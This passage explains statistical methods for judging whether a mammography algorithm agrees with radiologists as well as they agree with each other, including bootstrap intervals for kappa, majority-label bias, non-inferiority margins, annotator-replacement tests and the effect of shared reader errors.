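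If the interval for the difference between two kappas includes zero, that doesn't show that the kappas are equal. In the CT study of blood clots, Vanbelle and Albert compared three ways of spacing the images. Kappa with ultrasound was 0.95, 0.84 and 0.83, and the test found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.48). But ultrasound had found clots in only 10 of the 107 patients, and CT disagreed with ultrasound in only one, three and three patients, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference of that size. Researchers should decide separately, before they see the data, how small a difference they would accept.

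For three or more kappas, Vanbelle and Albert replace the single interval with an overall test, Hotelling's T², which uses the variation and correlation of the kappas across resamples. They recommend more than 1,000 resamples. In their simulations of three equal kappas with 50 to 100 cases, the test gave a false positive in 5.6% to 8.9% of data sets, above the intended 5%. Vanbelle's R function *boot.pair* runs this kind of comparison and returns the kappas, their correlations and an interval for each difference. When several clinicians rate the same patients under two conditions, such as with and without an algorithm's help, researchers could also use the variance formula that Cao et al. (2016) derived for the intraclass version of kappa.

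In a study with several readers, the program can compute the average algorithm–reader kappa and the average reader–reader kappa in every resample and subtract one from the other. Both averages should use the same women, because the two kappas may describe different groups if some labels are missing. In a small study of swallowing problems, Vanbelle found a kappa of 0.84 for one comparison using every available rating and 0.75 using only patients with complete ratings.

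### When every reader agrees

The bootstrap can only reuse the cases in the study. If the raters never disagreed, every resample contains only agreements, every kappa is 1, and the interval has no width.

This happened in *Characterization of Novel MRI Findings in Idiopathic Granulomatous Mastitis* (2026), a breast MRI study by Işık, Öztürk and Alper. Two radiologists independently reviewed scans of 45 women with a benign inflammation that can look like cancer. The researchers calculated a percentile bootstrap interval for kappa from 3,000 resamples and an exact interval for the percentage agreement. The table shows three of the MRI features.

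| Feature | Women with it | Agreement | Exact interval for agreement | Kappa | Bootstrap interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted glandular tissue | 33 | 41 of 45 | 78.8% to 97.5% | 0.795 | 0.579 to 0.951 |
| Ring-like enhancement | 21 | 45 of 45 | 92.1% to 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Nipple retraction | 5 | 45 of 45 | 92.1% to 100% | 1.000 | None given |

An interval of 1.000 to 1.000 overstates the certainty, because a sample of 45 women is too small to rule out an occasional disagreement. The lower limit of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the lowest true agreement that could plausibly produce this result. Here it is 92.1%, because radiologists who agreed on 92.1% of such women in the long run would still agree on all 45 in 2.5% of studies. André and colleagues call intervals that shrink to a single point misleading for the same reason.

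The missing interval for nipple retraction probably has a related cause. Only five women had the feature, and about 0.5% of resamples, or 15 in 3,000, would include none of them. In those resamples, both radiologists would have given every woman the same label, and kappa would be undefined.

When p_o is 1, switching to BCa doesn't help. None of the resampled kappas is below the original, so z₀ is infinite, and leaving out one woman at a time never changes kappa, so the skewness correction can't be calculated. The quick formula also fails, because its standard error is zero.

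The collapse can also happen when agreement in the population is just short of perfect and the sample contains no disagreements. This may explain a result in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024), which examined bootstrap intervals for comparing two proportions, with samples of 30 and 60. The intervals were meant to have 90% coverage, but their worst-case coverage was zero.

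Researchers can instead calculate the exact interval for agreement and convert its lower limit to kappa, keeping the label frequencies as observed. The lower limit of 92.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.84 for ring-like enhancement and about 0.60 for nipple retraction, where chance agreement is much higher. These values are approximate, but they show that the two perfect kappas are not equally strong evidence. Even with no disagreements, a study would need 367 women for the lower limit for agreement to reach 99%.

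## Judging the algorithm against agreement among radiologists

Papers on mammography algorithms often conclude that the algorithm agrees with radiologists as well as radiologists agree with each other. Checking this requires comparing the average kappa between the algorithm and each reader with the average kappa between each pair of readers on the same cases. Both averages must use the same categories and weights, and the readers must not have seen the algorithm's labels.

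*Breast density classification with deep convolutional neural networks* (Wu, Geras and colleagues, 2017) includes enough detail to make this comparison. The researchers trained a neural network on density categories from a collection of about 200,000 screening examinations. A medical student, a radiology resident and an attending (fully qualified) radiologist then graded the same 100 examinations as the network.

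| Pair | Kappa, four categories | Kappa, dense against non-dense |
|---|---|---|
| Student and resident | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Student and attending | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Resident and attending | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| **Average between readers** | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Network and student | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Network and resident | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Network and attending | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **Average between network and readers** | 0.54 | 0.67 |

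The averages fit the usual claim, but they depend heavily on the choice of readers. Without the medical student, the only reader–reader kappa for four categories is 0.43, while the network's average stays at 0.54, so the network would look clearly better than the readers instead of about equal. With 100 examinations and one fully qualified radiologist, this study can't show which result is closer to the truth.

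Performing "as well as radiologists" can also mean matching the average radiologist, the best one or every one. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, the three radiologists matched the reference density category on 37%, 59% and 68% of examinations, and the four language models on 51% to 57%. Every model did better than one radiologist and worse than the other two. A study should therefore report the algorithm's kappa with each reader as well as the averages.

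Many published comparisons use two agreement figures measured under different conditions. *A Multi-site Study of a Breast Density Deep Learning Model* (2020) reports that a network matched the original report's density category on 82.2% of examinations, and its results table also lists 67.4% agreement between radiologists, taken from another study. That figure, and the 82.8% given for dense versus non-dense, match the American routine-practice data described earlier, in which two radiologists read mammograms of the same woman taken more than a year apart. Some of the women's breasts had changed in the meantime. The network and the radiologist labelled the same images, which made agreement easier.

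*Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) makes a different mismatched comparison. Four breast radiologists assessed real and computer-generated images of 40 cases. Kappa between the labels for the real and generated versions was higher than Fleiss' kappa between readers on every categorical task. But the researchers paired the labels by reader, so the first kappa measures each radiologist's agreement with themselves. Readers nearly always agree with themselves more than with others, so the fair benchmark would be the same radiologists' agreement across two readings of the real images.

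### Why an algorithm can agree with readers better than they agree with each other

If some disagreements among readers come from mistakes, an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes should disagree with readers less often than they disagree with each other. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose a yes/no label has a correct answer, which is "yes" for half the cases. Each rater has a fixed accuracy, the same for "yes" and "no" cases, and raters make errors independently.

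Two raters with accuracies p and q give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the cases. Chance agreement is 0.5. Putting these into Cohen's formula gives

κ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Each bracket is one rater's kappa with the truth. A reader who is right on 85% of cases has a kappa of 0.70 with the truth, and two such readers have a kappa of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 with each other.

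| Algorithm's accuracy | Kappa with the truth | Kappa with a reader who is right on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The algorithm with 95% accuracy has a higher kappa with the readers than they have with each other. A perfect algorithm has a kappa of 0.70 with each reader, because it disagrees with the reader on the 15% of cases that the reader gets wrong. Under the Moscow pass marks, an algorithm with that kappa would need revision.

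An algorithm's kappa with radiologists can therefore be higher than the radiologists' kappa with each other. James reports that work on text labelling similarly warned against treating agreement between annotators as a hard limit on performance. In this model, the limit is the square root of reader–reader kappa, so if reader–reader kappa is 0.49, the algorithm's kappa can reach at most 0.70. The same limit holds without the model's assumptions about errors, provided the label is yes/no, the readers are interchangeable and the algorithm's kappa is an average over them.

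The limit helps spot problems. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the three readers had an average kappa of 0.64 with one another when classifying breasts as dense or non-dense, so the limit is 0.80. If an algorithm has an average kappa of 0.95 with individual readers on such a set, the readers may have seen the algorithm's labels.

Some researchers divide the algorithm's average kappa with the radiologists by the radiologists' average kappa with one another. *Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) calls the result the agreement ratio and interprets a value above 1 as meaning that the algorithm is better than the average annotator. In the model, the ratio for the 95% algorithm would be 0.63/0.49, or 1.29. Wang and colleagues first pass each kappa through an S-shaped function that squeezes the values together, which lowers the ratio to 1.05. With this function, even the perfect algorithm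 would get 1.08. A ratio is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the two kappas.

### How a majority label distorts the comparison

A panel majority is usually more accurate than any one of its members. If three readers are each right on 85% of cases, all three are right on 61.4% and exactly two are right on 32.5%, so the majority is right on 93.9%. Scoring the algorithm that is right on 95% of cases against this majority instead of a single reader raises its kappa from 0.63 to 0.79, although the algorithm's labels are the same.

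Comparing that 0.79 with the readers' 0.49 would make the algorithm's lead look more than twice as large as it is. An algorithm that is right on 78% of cases would have a kappa of 0.49 with the majority, so it would seem to match readers who are right on 85%.

The opposite mistake is to score each reader against a majority that includes the reader's own vote. With three readers, a reader differs from that majority only when the other two agree on a different answer. This happens on 12.75% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.745. A fourth reader of the same accuracy, but with no vote, would have a kappa of only 0.615 with the same majority. Even a panel member who tossed a coin for every case would have a kappa of about 0.25, because the coin decides the majority whenever the other two disagree.

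The table shows what happens to an algorithm exactly as accurate as the readers, at 85%.

| Algorithm scored against | Algorithm's kappa | Readers scored against | Readers' kappa | The algorithm looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader | 0.49 | Each other | 0.49 | Equal |
| Majority of three | 0.615 | Each other | 0.49 | Better |
| Majority of three | 0.615 | Majority that includes their own vote | 0.745 | Worse |

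The advantage of having a vote shrinks as the panel grows. With five readers who are each 85% accurate, a panel member has a kappa of 0.71 with the majority, compared with 0.66 for an outside reader.

Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists with their own majority in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. Seventeen radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-rays, three to each X-ray, and recorded whether they agreed with the findings a language model had suggested. For these judgements, kappa between individual radiologists and the majority of the three was 0.622 (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.651), which Wei and colleagues describe as substantial agreement.

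The kappa between pairs of radiologists must be much lower than their 0.622 with the majority. When three readers split two to one, one of the three differs from the majority, but two of the three pairs disagree. Disagreement between pairs is therefore twice the disagreement with the majority. If individual radiologists said "disagree" about as often as the majority did, the pairwise kappa is roughly 1 − 2 × (1 − 0.622), or 0.24, which is "fair" on the same verbal scale. In the accuracy model, a fourth radiologist of similar skill would have a kappa of about 0.34 with the majority. Comparing an algorithm's 0.34 with the radiologists' 0.62 would make it look far worse than them even if it were just as good.

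Leave-one-out scoring removes this advantage. The researcher takes one reader off the panel, scores both that reader and the algorithm against the remaining readers, and repeats this for every reader. With three readers, the remaining two may disagree, so it is simplest to average the kappas with each of them, which gives the pairwise comparison again. With larger panels, researchers can use the majority or median of the remaining readers, with a rule for ties. They must score the algorithm against the same reduced panels because a majority of four readers is a different standard from a majority of five.

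### Deciding how much worse is acceptable

Even in a fair comparison, the difference between the two average kappas has some sampling error, which a bootstrap interval can show. To claim that the algorithm agrees with readers "as well as" they agree with each other, researchers also need to choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall in the algorithm's average kappa that they would accept. The algorithm is non-inferior if the whole interval for the difference (algorithm minus readers) lies above minus the margin.

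The examples below use a margin of 0.05. The difference is the average algorithm–reader kappa minus the average reader–reader kappa.

| Difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 | Inconclusive |
| 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | Non-inferior |
| −0.03 | −0.045 to −0.015 | Non-inferior, though slightly lower |
| −0.09 | −0.12 to −0.06 | Worse than the margin allows |
| 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 | Non-inferior, and higher |

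A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that agreement is equal. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, a study of rectal cancer scans, compared the agreement between its algorithm and senior radiologists with the agreement between senior and mid-level radiologists, and found no significant difference (Z = 1.787, p = 0.074). With that Z value, the 95% interval runs from just beyond zero to about twice the observed difference, so the data are compatible with equal agreement and also with a much larger gap than the one observed.

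Researchers need to fix the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose one just wide enough for the algorithm to pass. For a label that splits cases evenly, a drop of 0.05 in kappa means about 25 more disagreements per 1,000 women. That may be tolerable if the label determines which density notice a woman gets, but probably not if it determines whether she has a biopsy.

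A narrower non-inferiority margin requires more cases. In the earlier example of two correlated kappas on 200 mammograms, the standard error of the difference was 0.040. If the true kappas were equal, a study would need about 1,000 mammograms for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 0.05, and about 250 with a margin of 0.10.

An equivalence test, which requires the difference in kappa to be neither too low nor too high, is the wrong test here. The perfect algorithm in the model would fail it because its kappa of 0.70 is so far above the readers' 0.49.

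### Interchangeability

Radiologists who want to replace one type of scan with another often have no reference standard either. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, recommend a method called interchangeability. Researchers measure how often two readers agree when both use the current scan, and how often they agree when one uses the new scan. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the individual equivalence index. A positive index means the new scan adds disagreement.

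*MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* used the index to test a simplified scanning protocol. The researchers counted two readers as agreeing only if they assessed an item identically, and calculated the confidence interval from 1,000 bootstrap samples of patients. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* applied the index to a hip angle in children. Its researchers set a margin of 3° in advance and required the upper confidence limit for the square root of the index to be below that margin.

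To test an algorithm, researchers replace one reader with it, as *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* did with software and three physicians. The index is the readers' agreement with each other minus the algorithm's agreement with them. In the accuracy model, readers agree with each other on 74.5% of cases. An algorithm with 95% accuracy agrees with them on 81.5%, which gives an index of −7 percentage points. An algorithm with 80% accuracy agrees with them on 71%, which gives an index of +3.5 points.

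The index uses raw agreement, which avoids comparing two kappas with different chance terms but becomes a weakness when the label is rare. The algorithm described earlier, which never recalls anyone, agrees on 95% of women with a radiologist who recalls 5 in every 100. If two such radiologists have 3 of those recalls in common, they agree with each other on 96%, so the algorithm's index is only one percentage point. The kappas differ much more, at 0.58 between the radiologists and 0 between the algorithm and either of them.

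Omoumi and Obuchowski also compare the types of disagreement. This matters for density because an algorithm could disagree with radiologists as often as they disagree with each other, but always by calling dense breasts non-dense. Omoumi and Obuchowski add that a new method needs to be interchangeable with the old one for every kind of information the old one provides. Good agreement on density therefore doesn't justify using an algorithm's lesion descriptions.

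### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned leave-one-out scoring into a formal test. They designed it for language models that label text or images in place of people, but it works for any algorithm. The test requires at least three people who have labelled the same cases, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

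1. Leave out one reader. For each case, find the share of the remaining readers whose label matches the algorithm's, and the share whose label matches the left-out reader's.
2. Count how often the algorithm's share is at least as high as the reader's, and how often the reader's is at least as high as the algorithm's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the algorithm's rate is higher than the reader's rate minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of using an algorithm.
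4. Repeat for every reader, with a correction for running several tests.
5. If the algorithm wins against at least half the readers, conclude that it can replace a reader.

For categorical labels, Calderon and colleagues count only exact matches as agreement, so a disagreement between B and C is treated the same as one between A and D. For ordered labels, researchers can score the numerical distance between the labels instead.

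The margin ε should be chosen carefully, because ties make the difference between the algorithm and a reader look smaller. In the accuracy model with three readers at 85%, the two rates differ by only 0.7 times the difference in accuracy. With ε at 0.1, an algorithm that is right on 71% of cases would pass in a large enough study, although its kappa with readers is 0.29, compared with 0.49 between readers. With ε at 0.2, an algorithm that is right on 57% would pass, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Anyone using this test on medical images should first work out what their chosen margin means in accuracy or kappa.

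The alternative annotator test also needs the same readers to label every case. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*, which suits designs like the one in *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, where three of seven radiologists graded each group of women. In each bootstrap round, their test resamples the cases, draws a few human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the algorithm's label. It then compares agreement within the mixed panel with agreement within the all-human panel. The algorithm passes if the 5th percentile of the difference, after adding the margin, is above zero.

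Their default margin allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If readers have a kappa of 0.49, disagreement is 0.51 and the margin is about 0.05. But in a panel of three, the algorithm takes part in only two of the three pairs, so a drop of 0.05 in the panel's kappa corresponds to a drop of nearly 0.08 in algorithm–reader kappa, assuming the 10% applies in full to panels of three. In the model, an algorithm that is right on 80% of cases would just pass.

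In simulations, Omar and colleagues' test made more correct decisions than the alternative annotator test, and about 100 cases were often enough. On 20 real datasets, language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 with the best prompting technique for each model. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

Replacing one reader changes the group's agreement even less in a larger panel. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) replaced each of eight readers in turn with the language model GPT-4o and recalculated the whole group's agreement each time. Eight readers form 28 pairs, and only seven include the model. If the readers' average kappa were 0.49, a model that labelled at random would lower it only to 0.37. The average over the seven pairs that include the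 model would fall to 0, so it is a more sensitive measure of the model.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The formula κ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) can also be used to estimate kappa with the truth from kappa between readers. If two equally accurate readers err independently and have a kappa of 0.49 with each other, each has a kappa of √0.49, or 0.70, with the truth. Dividing the algorithm's kappa with the readers by 0.70 then gives its kappa with the truth. For the 95% accurate algorithm, this is 0.63/0.70, or 0.90.

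Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a general version for comparing two groups of people who label the same items. They calculate cross-kappa, the agreement between pairs made up of one person from each group, and divide it by the product of the square roots of the agreement within each group. They tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

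Suppose radiologists at one hospital have a kappa of 0.64 with each other and those at another have 0.49. If both groups apply the same standard, the kappa between the hospitals should be about √0.64 × √0.49, or 0.56. If it were 0.45 instead, the normalised value would be 0.45/0.56, or 0.80, which would suggest that the hospitals apply different standards. This check is useful before testing an algorithm from one hospital against readers from another.

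An algorithm that always gives the same image the same label has an internal agreement of 1, so the correction only requires dividing by the square root of the readers' agreement. For the dense/non-dense labels of Wu and colleagues, this gives 0.67/√0.64 = 0.84 for the network, compared with 0.80 for the readers. Under the model's assumptions, these values correspond to accuracies of 92% for the network and 90% for the average reader. "Accuracy" here means closeness to the readers' shared standard, because there is no other way to check a density label.

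Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove bounds that don't require exactly equal or independent readers. They show that readers' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that one reader being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Their strict version includes each reader's perfect agreement with themselves in the average, which makes the limit looser when there are few readers. They also show that an algorithm's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority label if, when the majority is wrong, the algorithm is at least as likely to give the right label as to repeat the mistake.

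In the accuracy model, readers agree on 74.5% of cases, so their accuracy is at most √0.745, or 86.3%. The 95%-accurate algorithm agrees with the majority of three readers on 89.5% of cases, so its accuracy is at least 89.5%. These bounds show that the algorithm is more accurate than the average reader without using the correct answers. But with only three readers, the strict upper limit on average reader accuracy is 91%, which is above 89.5%, so the proof fails. Even with the 86.3% limit, a study would need about 4,500 cases to reach 95% confidence by Xu and colleagues' method, because the gap between the two bounds is small and the method's formula for sampling error is conservative.

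### When readers make the same mistakes

The main objection to the accuracy model is that readers' errors are often not independent. Two radiologists reading the same unclear image are likely to have trouble with it for the same reason, and an algorithm trained on radiologists' labels may too.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this pattern in text. They had 13 language models and three human coders apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most with each other on the texts that also divided the people, and they agreed more with the people where the people agreed more among themselves.

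If the only change to the model is that readers find the same cases difficult, the results change only moderately. Suppose readers are always right on half the cases and right 70% of the time on the other half. Their accuracy is still 85%, but their kappa with each other rises from 0.49 to 0.58. A perfect algorithm's kappa with them is still 0.70. As long as, on each case, most readers are right, a perfect algorithm agrees with them at least as well as they agree with each other.

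The result changes when nearly everyone misreads certain images. Suppose every reader gives the same wrong label on 10% of cases, makes independent errors on the rest, and again has an overall accuracy of 85%.

| Raters compared | Accuracy | Kappa, independent errors | Kappa, readers all wrong on the same 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 85% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Perfect algorithm and a reader | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
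| Algorithm with its own errors and a reader | 95% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Algorithm that repeats only the readers' shared errors and a reader | 90% | – | 0.90 |

When readers share errors, the perfect algorithm has a lower kappa with them than they have with each other. The algorithm with the highest kappa is the one that learned the readers' mistakes, and it is less accurate than the two above it in the table. The perfect algorithm would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05, while the 90% algorithm would pass. Interchangeability and the alternative annotator test would also favour the 90% algorithm, because they use the readers' labels as the standard.

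The methods that estimate accuracy fail in the same way. Dividing 0.90 by √0.81 gives an estimated kappa of about 1 between the imitating algorithm and the truth, although the algorithm is wrong on 10% of cases. The algorithm also violates the condition for Xu and colleagues' lower bound, because it repeats the majority's mistakes.

With at least three readers, researchers can look for signs that the independence assumption is wrong. Under the model, they can calculate a reader's kappa with the truth from the three kappas between readers. For the resident in the study by Wu and colleagues, it is √(0.69 × 0.60/0.64), or 0.80, on dense versus non-dense. An algorithm with independent errors should have a kappa of at most 0.80 with the resident, but the network had 0.83. With only 100 examinations, a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. A large gap in a bigger study would suggest that the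 algorithm and that reader share errors or habits. The check can't detect an error that all the readers share, because such an error raises every kappa.

When later outcomes reveal the correct answer, researchers can check who was right in each disagreement. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, compared cancer detection by an algorithm and by radiologists at three levels of experience. Where the algorithm and a consultant disagreed, the algorithm was right in 174 of 319 readings (55%). It was right in 63% of its disagreements with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. Counting every disagreement as the algorithm's error would therefore have been wrong most of the time, even against the consultants. Researchers can't make the same check for a density category, so a gap between the two kappas, in either direction,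 doesn't show whether the algorithm or the readers were closer to the truth.

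## When the radiologists' labels are treated as the truth

Papers on mammography algorithms often call the label they score against the "ground truth". *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) traces the term to meteorology, where it means what people observe on the ground instead of by remote sensing. An observer on the ground can check a satellite's report of rain by seeing whether it is raining, but a radiologist who grades breast density looks at the same image as the algorithm, so the radiologist's label is only another reading of that image.

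Researchers also use the term "ground truth" for different things. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, a study of British screening, the ground truth for density was the output of another program, Volpara, and "dense" meant the quarter of women with the highest readings. In *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, an Australian study, software graded density, and the ground truth was the cancers doctors diagnosed at screening or within the next 24 months.

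The term can therefore blur three questions, which need different evidence.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the algorithm match the readers? | Kappa and the full table of counts |
| Are the readers right? | Evidence that doesn't come from readers, such as a biopsy |
| Does the label predict what people use it for? | Later outcomes, such as cancers that a mammogram missed |

Doctors can agree on a wrong diagnosis, as a skin cancer study shows. In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists labelled 204 images of skin lesions. On whether a lesion was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the average kappa between pairs was 0.91. They agreed much less on some visible features of the lesions, which no biopsy can check. Doctors had biopsied 91 of the lesions, and 88 were this cancer. All four dermatologists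 had wrongly diagnosed the cancer in the other three, but kappa counts those cases as agreement.

### How errors get into the reference label

Radiologists at one hospital may share a threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious, and an algorithm trained on their reports learns it. If the same radiologists then judge the algorithm, their shared errors count as correct answers. Collecting more mammograms from that hospital doesn't help, because all its labels are shifted in the same direction.

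Silva-Clavería and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels affects an algorithm. They trained the same network twice on the same 1,230 images, once with one dermatologist's labels and once with labels inferred from those of all four dermatologists. The two versions reported the same set of features for only 55.5% of the 204 test images, though a match required agreement on all seven possible features.

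An algorithm trained on imperfect readers' labels can be more accurate than those readers. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which models trained to mimic experts' predictions did better than the experts on new cases. This is probably because a reader's random errors go in different directions and partly cancel out during training. The algorithm still learns the habits that readers share, since those consistently push the labels in the same direction.

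Discussion can also introduce error. In the accuracy model used earlier to compare kappas, three readers who are each right on 85% of cases produce a majority label that is right on 93.9%. If two of them always defer to a senior colleague in discussion, the consensus label is right on only 85%. A paper could describe either label as the consensus of three radiologists. Researchers can check for deference if each reader records a label before the discussion. If the consensus matches the senior reader's first label in nearly every dispute, it is in effect one person's opinion.

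Dropping cases that have no majority label removes the hardest ones. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in practice. For results that are neither positive nor negative, it suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them as positive and once as negative.

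A density study can treat ties between B and C in the same way. Suppose an algorithm matches the majority on 160 of 180 mammograms (89%), and the readers are tied on another 20. If the algorithm called 12 of the tied mammograms B and 8 of them C, it would match on 86% of all 200 if ties count as B, and on 84% if they count as C. Reporting either figure is less misleading than reporting 89%, which leaves out the ties.

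### When two raters agree and are both wrong

The FDA guidance includes a worked example in which the truth is known. The same 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition, take a new test and an older one. The two tests give the same result for 211 people, and kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.87.

| Comparison | People on whom they match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| New test and older test | 211 of 220 | 0.87 |
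| New test and the truth | 212 of 220 | 0.89 |
| Older test and the truth | 205 of 220 | 0.80 |

Both tests were wrong about the same seven people. If their errors had been independent, the tests would have been wrong together about only one or two. The shared errors raise the agreement between the tests, which is why the older test agrees better with the new one than with the truth.

If researchers had treated the older test as the truth, they would have counted all nine disagreements as the new test's errors, although it was right in eight of them. They would also have missed seven of its eight real errors, because the older test made the same ones. The new test would have seemed about as accurate as it really is, with nine apparent errors instead of eight, but an engineer who used those nine cases to improve it would have been teaching it to copy the older test's mistakes.

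As the accuracy model showed, an algorithm's kappa with radiologists can be high because the algorithm shares their errors or low because it avoids them. According to the FDA, no statistical method can determine from such a comparison whether poor agreement means the new test is better or worse than the old one.

### Re-reading only the disagreements

Researchers sometimes send the disagreements to an expert and correct the reference label when the expert agrees with the algorithm. The FDA calls this discrepant resolution and advises against it. In its example, two tests disagree on nine people, who then have a further test that is always right. The further test agrees with the new test in eight cases. Correcting the older test's results in those eight cases raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the new test is right for only 96.4% of people. Both tests are wrong about seven other people,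 and those errors remain because nobody re-examined the cases on which the tests agreed.

This procedure can only raise agreement, whoever the expert is. In the invented table of 200 mammograms, the algorithm and the radiologist disagreed on dense versus non-dense for 26. If someone settled each of those by tossing a coin, about 13 of the new labels would match the algorithm's. Agreement would rise from 87% to 93.5%, and kappa from 0.74 to 0.87.

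Adjudication is reasonable when it doesn't depend on the algorithm. Two readers label every case, and a third settles their disagreements before the researchers look at the algorithm's labels. The third reader still can't correct errors that the first two share. For breast density, the third reader also has no better access to the truth than the other two.

For lesions, researchers can sometimes use a much better check, such as pathology. The FDA describes a design that applies this check to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements. In its example, if researchers checked 60 of the 211 agreed cases and found two errors, that would suggest about seven errors among all 211. They could then estimate the accuracy of both tests, using a formula that allows for the sampling.

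### Estimating a hidden label from several readers

A majority vote gives every reader the same weight, even if one is much more reliable. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an alternative in 1979. Their method treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with each reader's error rates. Silva-Clavería and colleagues used it for their inferred labels. For dense versus non-dense, it works as follows:

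1. Start with the vote. If two of three readers call a mammogram dense, give it a two-thirds probability of being dense.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common dense breasts are and how often each reader is right on dense and on non-dense breasts.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate each mammogram's probability of being dense, giving more weight to the more reliable readers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

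Suppose the method estimates that half of the breasts are dense, that readers 1 and 2 are right 80% of the time, and that reader 3 is right 95% of the time. Readers 1 and 2 call a mammogram dense, and reader 3 calls it non-dense. The probability that the breast is dense and the readers give these labels is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.016. The probability that it is non-dense and they give these labels is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.019. Given the labels, the probability that the breast is dense is therefore 0.016/(0.016 + 0.019), or 46%. The majority label would be "dense", but reader 3's label is slightly more probable under the method.

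In step 2 of the next round, this mammogram counts as 0.46 of a dense breast and 0.54 of a non-dense one. Reader 3's accuracy on dense breasts is the sum of the dense fractions over the mammograms that reader 3 called dense, divided by their sum over all mammograms.

The gain over a majority vote may be small. In the skin study, the two methods gave the same labels for 200 of the 204 images, whereas pairs of dermatologists agreed on an average of only 128. Using four density categories is also harder, because it means estimating 12 error rates for each reader. In a set of 200 mammograms with 18 in category D, the error rates for D would depend on those 18.

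A bigger problem is that the method assumes readers err independently. In the earlier example of shared errors, each reader was right on 85% of cases, but all gave the same wrong label on 10%. With three such readers, the method would estimate that each is right on 95%. Three readers who really were right on 95%, with independent errors, would produce the same pattern of votes. More votes alone therefore could not distinguish the two explanations.

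The FDA also warns that different models for estimating a hidden truth can fit the data equally well and still give very different accuracies, and it recommends reporting results from a range of models and assumptions. A density study could report its estimated accuracy assuming independent errors, and again assuming, for example, 5% and 10% shared errors.

### Outside panels and the spread of labels

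Comparing an algorithm with radiologists from other hospitals, who supplied none of its training labels, can reveal habits it learned from its own hospital. Suppose its kappa on the same mammograms is 0.75 with the home panel and 0.60 with an outside panel. If the readers in each panel agree equally well with one another, the algorithm has probably learned the home panel's habits. The drop doesn't show which panel has the better threshold. The two panels may also share errors, since both learned from the same BI-RADS definitions and example images.

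Researchers can also keep all the readers' labels instead of reducing them to one. Suppose four of seven readers put a mammogram in category B and three put it in C. If the majority label is treated as the truth, an algorithm scores 0 whether it answers C or D. If its score is instead the share of readers who chose the same answer, it gets 3/7 for C and 0 for D.

Many algorithms also give a probability for each category, and researchers can compare these with the shares of readers who chose B (57%) and C (43%). An algorithm that gives B a probability of 55% and C 45% describes this breast better than one that gives B 99%. Both answers would count as equally correct if they were scored against the majority label.

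Scoring an algorithm against the spread of readers' labels requires more readers than most studies have, because with three readers the share choosing a given label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This method also can't distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous breast from disagreement caused by a careless reader. And because the readers still supply the standard, a habit they all share produces agreement that looks like certainty.

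### What to call the result

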